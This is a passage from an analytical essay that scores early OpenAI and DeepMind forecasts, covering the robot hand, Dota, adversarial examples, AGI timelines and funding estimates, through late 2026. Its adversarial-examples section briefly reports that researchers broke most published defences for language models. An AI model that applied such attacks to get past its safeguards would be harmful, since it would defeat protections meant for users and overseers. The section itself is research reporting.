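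He added that no one should pass the Turing test by then. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine, and usually also a person, and tries to tell which is which. The organisers of a 2014 event in London had already claimed a pass for a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy and fooled a third of the judges, but few researchers took the claim seriously. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported a much better test in 2025, in which each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time when it wasn't. A longer test or expert judges might give a different result, but Sutskever was right on any serious version of the test. He was also right that convincing chatbots would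 come first.

Robotics was his worst three-year prediction. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, and robots move goods around many warehouses, but each does one kind of work in places its makers have mapped or prepared for. Household robots are much less capable. When the company 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it told customers that a remote human operator could guide the robot through chores it had not learned. By October 2026 nobody had built a robot that could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and do whatever a person could, and "completely solved" would require much more than that.

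### The robot hand

OpenAI predicted three times that a robot hand would soon solve a Rubik's cube. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever wrote that within six months a hand would solve the cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese exercise balls. In a 20 July report, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he wrote that the hand could solve the cube in simulation and that he expected the physical robot to do so in September. In December 2018 Altman planned to show all three tricks by the end of March. According to OpenAI's *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), the physical hand could still only manipulate a block in July 2018. It solved the cube in October 2019, but the announcement did not cover spinning a pen or rotating the balls.

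The June forecast also named a method, hindsight experience replay (HER). When a robot misses its goal, HER treats the position the robot reached as the goal, so the robot learns from failed attempts too. OpenAI eventually used the reinforcement learning code from its Dota project and a new technique called automatic domain randomization instead. If the method counts, the June forecast was wrong. The table lists it as late because Musk had much more reason to care about what the robot could do than about the algorithm.

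The network trained only in simulation, and automatic domain randomization helped it handle the differences between the simulated hand and the real one. Training started in a single simulated world. Whenever the network did well enough, the software widened the range of conditions, such as the size and weight of the cube or the friction of the fingers. The network therefore couldn't rely on any one set of physical details and had to adjust as it went.

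OpenAI's tests on an easier task show why its engineers needed this. The robot hand had to turn a block to a requested position up to 50 times in a row. A network trained under conditions that engineers had chosen manually averaged 42.5 successes in simulation but only 2.7 on the real robot. The engineers also reran a network from their earlier work, which had averaged 18.8 successes on the real hand. It now averaged 4.0, presumably because the equipment had changed. Irpan (2019), who worked on robot learning at Google, wrote that robot hardware is generally "terrible to work with".

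Even in October 2019 the hand was unreliable. It succeeded 60% of the time when the cube needed 15 turns and 20% of the time on the hardest scrambles, which need 26. These rates come from ten attempts, with a cube that had sensors inside to report the angles of its faces. When the system had to work out the angles from camera images, it managed the shorter sequence twice in ten attempts and the longer one not at all. (A standard algorithm chose the moves in every case, so the network only had to carry them out. This seems fair, because Sutskever had listed the forecast under robotics.)

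The low success rates come partly from the length of the task. The hardest sequence took 43 steps, counting the times the hand had to flip the whole cube over. If every step is equally likely to work, the chance of finishing is

*P* = *p*⁴³,

where *p* is the chance that one step works. A 20% success rate implies that *p* is about 0.96. Raising it to 0.99 would bring the success rate to about 65%. The hand actually failed more often during the first few steps, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains how a robot that handles each turn quite well can still drop most cubes.

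### Adversarial examples and inhuman mistakes

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a program fail. For a classifier *f* and an image *x*, the attacker looks for a change *δ* such that

*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*), with no pixel changing by more than a small limit *ε*.

A person usually sees no difference between the two images, but the classifier may call a cat a computer.

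On 12 July 2017, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's defence against adversarial examples was starting to work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and that OpenAI would completely solve the problem by the end of August. Eight days later, he reported that OpenAI had released an adversarial example that fooled a camera from all angles. This attack made the problem look harder, since some researchers had hoped that changes of viewpoint would protect systems in the real world.

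Other people's defences soon failed too. In February 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked mainly by making it hard for an attacker to calculate which changes would help. They broke six of those seven completely and the seventh partly. By 2024 the best defended classifier on a standard test of small images still got about a quarter of the images wrong under attack. Language models have a similar weakness. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested 12 published defences for these models and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

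A defence fails if even one change within the limit causes a misclassification, so early success against known attacks is poor evidence that a defence is close to complete. Some later methods can prove that a classifier will withstand very small changes to a particular image, but they don't work for all images. Sutskever's forecast has not come true, even on a lenient reading.

Altman's hope for image classifiers in December 2018 was at least as demanding. He wanted to use unsupervised learning to build models that would never misclassify an image a person would get right, which he thought would imply some conceptual understanding. Every successful adversarial example is a mistake of this kind. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images and their captions, also made one without any hidden changes to the image. In 2021 OpenAI showed it an apple with a handwritten label reading "iPod", and CLIP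 classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. Altman gave no deadline, but if he meant 2019, as with the language goals in the same email, his hope was not met.

### Dota with five players, and Montezuma's Revenge

OpenAI (2018) announced on 25 June that its five-player program, OpenAI Five, would try to beat a team of top professionals in August at The International, the main annual Dota tournament, but might not succeed. In the third game of a trial match in early August, OpenAI let the audience choose the program's characters. The audience deliberately chose badly, and the humans won that game. At the tournament, the program lost both its games, although OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) claims it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each.

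It beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none on 13 April 2019. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement mainly to eight times as much training compute. The program had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota by then, up from 10,000 in August, and it won 99.9% of its games against the August version. (The comparison favours the newer version, because OpenAI ran it on rules the older one had not trained on.)

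The researchers misjudged the method as well as the date. They expected to need new algorithms, such as ones that plan at several levels of detail, but existing algorithms were enough with more compute. Sutskever came closer in June 2017, when he wrote that each five-player experiment would have to be at least ten times as large as a one-against-one experiment, which used more than 1,000 processor cores. A year later, OpenAI was using 128,000 processor cores.

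Altman had planned a more ambitious final tournament for early 2019, with an unrestricted game, a large cash prize, and entry open to any professional team. OpenAI instead held one event, against OG, under rules similar to those of the previous August. Brockman, in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, called it the program's last public event. Judged only as a final match against professionals, it was 13 days late, a ratio of 1.1, but the unrestricted tournament Altman had planned never took place.

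*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the program could handle only 17 of the game's 117 characters. It could not use items that let a player control several units at once, and hand-written scripts decided the order in which it bought items. Seventeen characters allow about 4.9 million matchups between two teams of five, compared with about 22 quadrillion for all 117.

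OpenAI had good reason to think it could add more characters, since going from 5 to 18 had barely slowed training. But when it tried as many as 25, the program played the new ones only about as well as a player in the top 5%, and it was not learning fast enough to reach a professional level with them before April. OpenAI believed it could fix this, but retired the program from competition two days after the match.

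OpenAI let the public play against the program for four days in April 2019. Berner and colleagues counted 7,257 games, and the program won 99.4% of them. Its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, often because they were losing. Excluding those games, it still won about 99%. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times, so it came much closer to being unbeatable than the one-against-one bot had in 2017.

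On 23 April 2018 Zilis told Musk that Altman thought OpenAI was on track to beat the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* shortly. The player has to climb ladders, avoid a skull and fetch a key before scoring any points. A program that presses buttons at random almost never gets that far, so ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from, and DeepMind's DQN had scored zero.

In July 2018 OpenAI reported a score of 74,500 from a program that had practised on pieces of one recorded human game, starting near the end and working backwards. In October it reported that another program had beaten the average human score without a recording. That program earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar screens, which it identified by how poor its predictions about them were. Altman's "shortly" might mean the ten weeks to July or the six months to October, and either seems to fit such a vague promise.

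### Short stories and conversation

GPT-2 appeared 59 days after Altman wrote that he hoped OpenAI's systems would generate short stories in 2019. OpenAI published a sample in which scientists discover English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, which was coherent for several paragraphs but had been picked from ten attempts. GPT-2's output was often repetitive or drifted off its subject, so the date would be later if the milestone requires stories that people would choose to read.

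The good dialogue bot Altman hoped for took longer. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers, who could get it to hold a conversation by having it continue the opening of a transcript. The ratio is 1.4 if GPT-3 counts as a good dialogue bot, which is a lenient reading, and 3.8 if the milestone is dated to ChatGPT instead. Altman was more cautious about language than about the robot hand. He said OpenAI "planned" the hand demonstrations and only "hoped" for the stories, but the stories came eight months before the cube demonstration.

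### Which claims did best

Stricter or looser criteria change relatively few verdicts. The most generous reading would add the theorem, the chatbots and *Montezuma's Revenge* to the claims that came true in time, for a total of five out of 15. The strictest would leave only the Turing test. The cube and the August Dota match don't count as on time under any reasonable reading.

Forecasts were somewhat more accurate for tasks that a computer can score than for physical tasks. The computer-scored tasks that OpenAI or others eventually achieved have a median ratio of 2.7, including the two one-against-one Dota forecasts (2.0 and 0.7). The physical claims have ratios of 2.9, 4.7, 11.3 and, for robotics as a whole, more than 3. The evidence is thin because three of the four physical ratios come from the same cube. Adversarial examples are also an exception, since a computer can easily check whether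 an attack works, but Sutskever's forecast about them was less accurate than any of his forecasts about robots.

Whether a claim required complete success seems to matter more. One good performance was enough to show that a program could beat OG or win the ICPC, but a single failure can refute a claim that OpenAI has solved adversarial examples or that a classifier never makes an inhuman mistake. None of the claims of complete success came true by its date, and most still have not. Sutskever's statement in July 2017 that the Dota bot was "no longer exploitable" was refuted in less than a month.

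Short-range promises were generally late by fewer years than three-year ones, but by more relative to their deadlines. The short-range promises that eventually came true were all less than three years late, while two of the three-year claims, the theorem and the first programming win, were more than five years late. But the three-year claims that came true have ratios of only 1.8 to 2.8, while the cube, which Sutskever had expected within ten weeks, has a ratio of 11.3. Part of the difference arises simply because the ratio is sensitive to short deadlines.

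The most accurate short forecast was that the one-against-one bot would beat all humans within a month. Sutskever based it on progress he could watch, as the bot got stronger with every day of training in the same game it would play at the tournament. For the cube, he had a success in simulation but no comparable record of progress on the real hand. He expected the move from simulation to the real hand to take about two months, and it took 27 months.

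## Predicted dates for general AI

AGI forecasts cover much longer periods than OpenAI's promises about Dota or the robot hand, so forecasters can revise them many times before the predicted date arrives. Legg's forecast is the most useful to check because he attached probabilities to it.

### Legg's curve

Legg traces his forecast to Ray Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview from October 2023, he said he had formed his view around 2001 after accepting Kurzweil's claims that computing power and the amount of data in the world would both grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that this growth would make algorithms that could exploit it increasingly valuable, so researchers would probably find some. Better algorithms would in turn justify spending more on computers and data. He expected developers in the 2020s to be able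 to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and he thought this would eventually lead to AGI. Developers could train models on that much data by 2023, so this part of his argument was right.

In the comments under Legg's 2009 post, Carl Shulman, who wrote about the risks of AI, asked how he could be 90% sure of an 18-year window, from 2018 to 2036, when equally able people disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed neuroscience, AGI and computing trends together. The ones he had asked gave roughly similar estimates, though he admitted he might have asked an unrepresentative group. Shulman then named the MIT researcher Josh Tenenbaum, who disagreed very strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," and added that he did not expect Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, to help much with AGI. Shulman had the stronger argument, because Legg had reasons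 to expect AGI within a few decades but not to be 90% sure of a particular 18-year window.

By 2011 Legg was describing his forecast as a log-normal distribution, on the assumption that nothing "crazy" such as a nuclear war happened. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the waiting time itself has a long tail of late dates. If the bell curve has mean *m* and spread (standard deviation) *s*, then

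most likely wait = e^(*m* − *s*²), median wait = e^*m*, average wait = e^(*m* + *s*²/2).

Counting from the end of 2009, Legg's most likely wait for AGI was 16 years (to 2025) and his average wait was 19 years (to 2028). Dividing the average by the most likely wait gives e^(1.5*s*²) = 19/16, so *s* is about 0.34 and the median wait is 17.9 years (to late 2027). On this curve, the shortest period with a 90% chance of including AGI's arrival is 2018 to 2038. That is close to the range he gave in 2009, so the curve fits his original post fairly well.

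### Repeating "50% by 2028"

Legg usually states his forecast as even odds of AGI by 2028, but on his blog 2028 was the mean. The late tail of the distribution pulls the mean above the median, and the fitted curve gives a 57% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Journalists have attributed the even odds to his old posts. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved* traces the 50-50 claim to his blog in 2011, and Nolan (2025), in *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, calls 2028 his long-standing "median forecast".

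In a 2011 interview, he gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, a 50% chance by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050. The median is only one year from the one on his blog, but the blog's curve reaches 90% in 2037, 13 years earlier than his interview answer. His three answers fit a log-normal curve with a spread of about 0.65, so he was roughly twice as uncertain in the interview as on his blog. On 31 December 2011, he wrote that his blog forecast was unchanged.

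Repeating the same odds for the same date is a bigger problem. If AGI has not arrived, the early part of the curve has dropped out, and what remains has to be rescaled. The curve gave a 37% chance of AGI by the end of 2025 and 57% by the end of 2028. If nothing arrived by the end of 2025, the chance of an arrival in the next three years is

(0.57 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.32.

| When Legg restated it | His chance of AGI by 2028 | Chance on the unrevised 2009 curve |
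|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 50% | 45% |
| March 2024 | 50% | 43% |
| December 2025 | 50% | 32% |
| September 2026 | 50% | 26% |
| Late 2026 | 65% | 24% |

The wider curve from the 2011 interview leaves less than 20% for the three years after 2025, which makes the gap larger. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), the presenter Hannah Fry praised Legg for staying "incredibly consistent", but keeping the same number by then required him to become more optimistic.

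He may have had good reason to. Going from 32% to 50% requires evidence that is about twice as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't. Language models that can write programs and hold a conversation could easily be such evidence. Legg told Patel that he saw no big obstacles and thought some years of research would probably solve the remaining problems. In September 2026 he was still "comfortable" with 50%, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. By then, the evidence had to be nearly three times as likely if AGI arrives by 2028 as if it doesn't.

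Inc. Russia later reported that Legg had raised the figure to 65%, which needs a factor of about six. The article connects the change with a series of AI-assisted research results in November 2026, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that had passed independent technical checks but was not yet recognised by the Clay Mathematics Institute. Even if the proof stands, it may not be the most relevant evidence, because Legg's remaining doubts about AI systems mostly concerned ordinary abilities, such as learning a job over several months, and a system can be very good at mathematics without having them.

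### Whether the definition became easier

Legg kept the same odds without lowering his standard for AGI, although his later term, "minimal AGI", suggests a lower one. He uses "minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He gave Patel almost the same definition in 2023 but simply called it AGI. "Full AGI" would also match exceptional people, such as a physicist who invents a new theory, and he expected it three to six years after minimal AGI.

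It is harder to compare this definition with the one he had in mind in 2009, because his post said only "roughly human level". His doctoral thesis had proposed a formal measure, which he developed with his supervisor Marcus Hutter:

intelligence of agent *A* = Σ 2^(−*K*(*E*)) · *V*(*A*, *E*).

The sum covers every environment *E* that a computer could simulate. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The formula captures the idea that intelligence means doing well at many different things, but it can't be used to judge a prediction about 2028, because nobody can compute *K* in general, its value depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, and the formula doesn't define what score counts as human-level. Legg told Patel that he had come to prefer human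 abilities as the reference point, partly because of the programming-language problem.

His current test for "minimal AGI" has two stages. A system would first have to match typical human performance on every task in a collection of perhaps thousands. A team with access to the system's inner workings would then spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. If the team found even one, the system would not qualify. OpenAI's early forecasts did worst on milestones like this, which require complete success.

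The test may be stricter than what Legg first had in mind. In the 2011 interview he called "human level" a rather vague term and expected a machine to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. The best systems of 2026 already fit that description. But in December 2025 he told Google DeepMind's podcast that AI was "not there yet", because it was poor at learning new skills over a long period and at reasoning about pictures, such as judging which of two cars is larger when one is further away. Legg had predicted in 2009 that sceptics would deny AGI when it came. In September 2026 he himself said it was premature to declare AGI achieved, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done so.

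He has been less consistent about the consequences. In March 2024, according to AI Business' *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024), he thought practical deployment was "decades away" because AI first had to become cheaper and robotics had to mature. By December 2025 he expected AI to do a lot of economically valuable work within a few years, and suggested that a job needing 100 software engineers might soon need 20. He still thought plumbers' jobs were safe for some time, so the distinction between office work and physical work explains part of the difference between his predictions.

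### Scoring what has already passed

Legg's predicted date of 2025 has passed, and by his own account AGI has not arrived. His full forecast is a probability distribution that also covers later years, and it has done reasonably well so far. The fitted curve gave a 37% chance of AGI by the end of 2025, for a Brier score of 0.14 on that question, better than the 0.25 for a 50% guess. The forecast would look much worse if AGI still hadn't arrived by the end of 2036, because the curve gives only an 11% chance of such a long wait.

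*Shane Legg*, an entry in AGIRecord's public tally of AI predictions, lists 2018 as Legg's predicted date for human-level AI and marks him wrong because the year passed without it. In the 2011 interview the entry cites, he gave only a 10% chance of AGI by 2018, which earns a near-perfect Brier score of 0.01. The compilers note that he gave a distribution, but they score the 2018 date as if it were his whole forecast. They also attribute to him a sentence about the mid-2020s, although he answered the interviewer's question about dates with only the three years.

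Legg made a more testable prediction on 31 December 2011. He expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, all essentially learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including some that were new to it.

| Ability | Separate systems by the end of 2019 | DeepMind's Gato, May 2022 |
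|---|---|---|
| Vision | Image classifiers | Described photographs |
| Hearing | Learned speech recognition | None |
| Movement | OpenAI's robot hand | Stacked blocks with a robot arm |
| Language | GPT-2 | Held simple conversations, with many mistakes |
| New problems | Limited | Stacked unfamiliar shapes about half the time |

By the deadline, researchers had built learned versions of the four basic abilities, but nobody had combined them in one system. Gato, a single neural network that DeepMind trained on about 600 tasks, including Atari games, later came close. If its lack of hearing doesn't matter, the prediction came true late, with a ratio of 1.3; if hearing is essential, the ratio is higher. Someone could perhaps have assembled a crude version in 2019 with enough effort, but Legg had predicted that he would see one, so that possibility doesn't make his date correct.

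He also gave the 2011 interviewer a warning sign, saying "we'll be getting close" when a machine can learn a really wide range of games from what it sees and transfer its understanding from one to another. Gato does not clearly meet this condition, because its developers trained it on recordings of other programs playing the games.

### Hassabis's twenty years

Hassabis has described DeepMind as a 20-year project that began in 2010, which would put AGI in about 2030. In a February 2024 interview with Patel, he said the project was on track. He was recalling the plan 14 years after the project began, so his account is much weaker evidence of what the founders originally expected than Legg's dated posts are.

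The dates Hassabis has given since then are easier to follow. In March 2025, Nolan reports, he told NBC News that AGI would probably arrive in five to ten years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists the later ones:

- in December 2025 he still said that AGI could be five to ten years away;
- in May 2026 he suggested around 2030, or possibly sooner;
- in October 2026 he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029.

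Within ten months, he had moved the later end of his range from 2035 to 2029, partly because of progress in agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use software tools. But he acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AGI more seriously, so these dates are partly meant to persuade. In April he had still listed continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems.

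Hassabis may also mean something harder by AGI than Legg does. According to CNA, Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system with the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which sounds more like Legg's full AGI. Legg's estimates would put full AGI between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI came in 2028. On that reading, Hassabis, who had been the more cautious of the two, became the more optimistic in 2026.

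### Musk's odds for DeepMind

In February 2016 Musk emailed OpenAI's other founders about the chance of "DeepMind creating a deep mind", by which he presumably meant AGI. He wrote, "Maybe it doesn't get past 50% in 2 to 3 years", but thought it would probably pass 10% (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

Musk's sentence can be read in two ways. He may have meant that DeepMind had a 10% to 50% chance of succeeding by early 2019. It didn't succeed, so his Brier score would be between 0.01 (for 10%) and 0.25 (for 50%). Or he may have meant that DeepMind's chance of success in any one year would rise above 10% by then. At exactly 10% a year from February 2019, DeepMind would have had about a 45% chance of still not succeeding by October 2026, so the lack of success is only weak evidence against his prediction. At 50% a year, that chance would have been about 0.5%.

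Musk told his colleagues in the same email that overestimating competitors was far better than underestimating them. Three days later, in a message approving higher pay for recruits, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He gave these odds while trying to get the organisation to hurry, and he had practically warned his colleagues that they would be too high.

He later made bolder predictions about AI in general. In March 2024 he predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he moved the date to the end of 2026 or 2027. Being smarter than any single human is a higher standard than Legg's, so these predictions are not simply updates of his 2016 odds.

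### Sutskever's and Brockman's dates

Sutskever's email of July 2017 contained OpenAI's most specific early date for AGI. He wrote that in "as little as four years", or as early as July 2021, an overnight experiment could use so much compute that researchers with the right algorithm might wake up to AGI. Finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments, which gives a date between July 2023 and July 2025.

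Those dates have passed. If AGI had not arrived by October 2026, the ratio was above 1.1 even for the latest of them. Sutskever could reply that "as little as" described the best case for hardware. The email also counts the time needed for the algorithm only from when the compute is available. The growth he expected would have meant a 10,000-fold increase in four years. At its actual growth rate of roughly fourfold a year, OpenAI's total computing power would have reached that level in early 2024, which moves the window for the algorithm to 2026–2028. On this reading, his forecast is still open, but he was wrong about when the hardware would be ready. Musk would have had no reason to read the email that way in 2017.

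Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and has since become more cautious. In November 2025 he told Patel that a system that could learn as well as a person, and then become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away, or between 2030 and 2045. He had also come to dislike the usual idea of AGI as a machine that can already do every job. He argued that people would not meet that standard, because they start out knowing very little and learn on the job.

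In a January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman said AGI might arrive within ten years, a period that ends in January 2028. Because he said only that it might, a later arrival would not refute him. Later events have supported his claim that he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people of this. Legg told an audience, as AI Business reported, that when he first gave his dates, most people thought AGI was 50 to 100 years away if it came at all. In April 2025, a Google DeepMind safety paper called 2030 plausible, while stressing that the timing was highly uncertain.

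| Forecast | Date for AGI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | Most likely 2025; 90% range 2018–2036 | Most likely year passed, distribution open |
| Musk on DeepMind, 2016 | 10% to 50% by early 2019, on one reading | Passed without AGI |
| Sutskever, 2017 | 2023 to 2025 at the earliest | Passed without AGI |
| Brockman, 2018 | Possible by January 2028 | Open |
| Hassabis, recalled in 2024 | About 2030 | Open |
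| Sutskever, 2025 | 2030 to 2045 | Open |
| Hassabis, 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | Open |
| Legg, 2026 | 50%, later 65%, by 2028 | Open |

The "passed without AGI" verdicts depend on Legg's view that nobody had built AGI by September 2026. Anyone who instead agrees with the executives at Nvidia and OpenAI that it had been built would call Sutskever's 2017 forecast only slightly late.

Between drafting its charter and publishing it in April 2018, OpenAI dropped the word "creative" from its definition of AGI. The published charter required "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Without "creative", the definition arguably covers physical work too. A system that runs only on a computer could therefore pass Legg's test and still fall short of OpenAI's, because robots remain far behind people at most manual jobs. By early 2025, Altman was writing that OpenAI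 knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". Dario Amodei was calling the term problematic, though he still expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within two to three years.

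## Forecasts of funding and revenue

OpenAI's founders always expected AGI to be expensive, but their estimates of the money they would need changed almost every year. In 2015 they planned to raise $100 million, and by March 2019 they expected to need "many billions". DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google instead, and Anthropic's founders were already asking investors for billions in 2023.

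### What OpenAI thought it needed

Brockman and Altman chose the $100 million figure before OpenAI opened. In November 2015, Musk told them it would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted them to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI announced the $1 billion in December and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years.

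OpenAI said the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, or roughly 13% of the announced sum. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, a summary of evidence from the 2026 trial, gives Musk's contributions between 2016 and 2020 as $38,191,066. Musk told Altman in October 2022 that he had provided "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding". By these figures, he gave less than 30% of the donations, though his share may have been larger in the first years.

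The original $100 million was a sensible budget for a laboratory that mainly pays salaries, but it failed because it left too little for computers. DeepMind tried to hire away the founding team in the week of the launch, so OpenAI raised their pay by $100,000 each. By February 2016, OpenAI was offering recruits a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000. At $300,000 each, its 55 employees in July 2017 would have cost $16.5 million a year, and $100 million would have lasted about six years.

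In September 2016, Microsoft offered OpenAI cloud computing with a list price of $60 million for $10 million over three years. In return, OpenAI would test Microsoft's software and promote its cloud service, Azure. Musk replied that the terms made him "feel nauseous", and within four days Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement and agreed that either side could leave at any time. The offer was worth $20 million of computing a year at list prices. Ten months after the offer, Sutskever asked for up to $18 million in a single year for processors and their running costs.

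In August 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis they wanted to raise much more than $100 million, because the data centre alone would cost that much. Her notes put a first round at $200 million to $1 billion. The round depended on forming a new company with Musk, and those talks collapsed in September. Brockman and Sutskever then thought a determined effort could raise hundreds of millions in donations, while Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions. Altman's estimate was much closer, since donors other than Musk gave only a little over $90 million in all the years OpenAI counted.

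The founders also considered an initial coin offering, in which an organisation sells digital tokens to the public. Zilis described it as a way for buyers to pay for computing in advance. Some of OpenAI's safety staff worried about unintended effects, and Musk refused to support it because he expected "a massive loss of credibility". OpenAI had dropped the idea by March 2018, which was probably the right decision because token prices fell heavily that year.

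Altman turned to investors who would accept a limit on their returns. In April 2018 he wanted to move on a first round within four to six weeks. OpenAI announced the round 46 weeks later. If "move" meant finish, that was 7.7 times as long as his upper estimate of six weeks.

| Date | Estimate | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Raise $100 million | By August 2017 the founders expected one data centre to cost that much |
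| December 2015 | $1 billion in commitments | About $130 million in donations |
| August 2017 | $200 million to $1 billion in a first round | No round until March 2019, when OpenAI expected to need many billions |
| September 2017 | Hundreds of millions in donations | A little over $90 million from donors other than Musk |
| December 2018 | Enough money for about two years | OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft seven months later |

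These estimates went out of date quickly because a laboratory that multiplies its spending every year soon uses up even a large sum. Sutskever warned Musk in July 2017 that hardware spending would have to rise exponentially. Suppose OpenAI had spent $18 million on hardware in the first year, as he asked, and tripled that each year. (Its computing power grew about fourfold a year and chips became about 1.35 times as good for the price, so tripling is roughly right.) The total after *n* years would be

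$18 million × (3^*n* − 1) / 2,

or $72 million after two years, $234 million after three and $720 million after four. A fund of $100 million would run out early in the third year, and $1 billion would run out early in the fifth. Ten times as much money would have bought OpenAI only about two more years.

In 2024, OpenAI wrote that its founders had realised in 2017 that they would need billions of dollars a year. But the sums they discussed in their emails that year were mostly far smaller, and the earliest demand for billions a year in *OpenAI Email Archives* came from Musk in December 2018.

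### Karpathy's case for Tesla

Karpathy was running Tesla's AI work when he wrote to Musk on 31 January 2018, so he was not a neutral judge of where OpenAI should go. He estimated DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at about $250 million, excluding compute, and guessed that they had since grown to about $500 million a year. He argued that Google's parent company, Alphabet, could easily afford that from its yearly profit of about $20 billion, while OpenAI was "burning cash" and Google could copy anything it published.

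Karpathy expected that turning OpenAI into a for-profit company would attract a lot of investment. But he thought that building a product from scratch would take a long time and distract the researchers, and that investors might push the company in the wrong direction. He also thought Apple and Amazon had the wrong culture for a partnership. He believed that Tesla, with OpenAI's help, could have a working self-driving system in two to three years, sell many more cars and use the revenue to pay for AI research. He could see nothing else with the potential to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade". Musk forwarded Karpathy's email to Sutskever and Brockman and called it exactly right, although he gave even Tesla only a small chance of becoming a counterweight to Google.

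Self-driving took longer than forecast. When the three years ended in January 2021, Tesla was testing a system that a driver had to supervise at all times. The company began carrying passengers in driverless taxis in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. Even if that counts as working, it took about 2.5 times as long as forecast.

Karpathy also expected self-driving to push Tesla's market value well into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Tesla was worth about $60 billion when he wrote and more than $800 billion three years later, even though the self-driving he expected had not arrived. But Tesla lost money in both 2018 and 2019, so it would have struggled to pay for OpenAI's computers when Microsoft began doing so.

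Karpathy's decade runs until January 2028, but his claim that no other route existed already looks wrong. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, more than the $800 billion Karpathy gave for Google. OpenAI's revenue is still less than half of Alphabet's 2017 revenue, and Karpathy did specify "sustainable" capital, so he could argue that OpenAI has yet to prove itself, but he would find it harder to explain how it raised so much.

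Karpathy's main error was to treat the product as separate from the research, when a language model turned out to be both. OpenAI offered customers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, about two weeks after publishing the research, and it made ChatGPT by adapting a model it already had. This would have been hard to foresee in January 2018, before GPT-1 existed. OpenAI's most impressive results at the time were in video games, and customers would not have paid billions of dollars for a program that played Dota.

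### Musk's 0%

In an email of 26 December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI a 0% chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", and added "Not 1%." The difference hardly affects his Brier score, which would be 1 for a forecast of 0% and 0.98 for a forecast of 1% if the event happened. It matters much more under the logarithmic loss that developers use to train language models, which would be finite for a forecast of 1% but infinite for 0%, because no evidence can persuade someone who really gives an event no chance.

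Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, more than seven times the total donations OpenAI had received. OpenAI agreed to use Azure as its only cloud provider, a bigger commitment than the promotion Musk had found distasteful in 2016. The investment was a dramatic change in resources in the ordinary sense of the phrase, so the forecast, which assumed no such change, would remain untested.

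But Musk wrote in the same email that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Microsoft's $1 billion, which came seven months later and was meant to last several years, fell well short of that. OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, before Microsoft had invested any more, and the training run probably cost less than $10 million. By then OpenAI was plainly relevant to Google. If Musk's figures define the condition, it was not met and his forecast was wrong.

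Some of the evidence came even earlier. Fifty days after Musk's email, OpenAI released GPT-2 with the staff and money it already had. One could reasonably call OpenAI relevant from that day, although most people outside the field had not heard of it.

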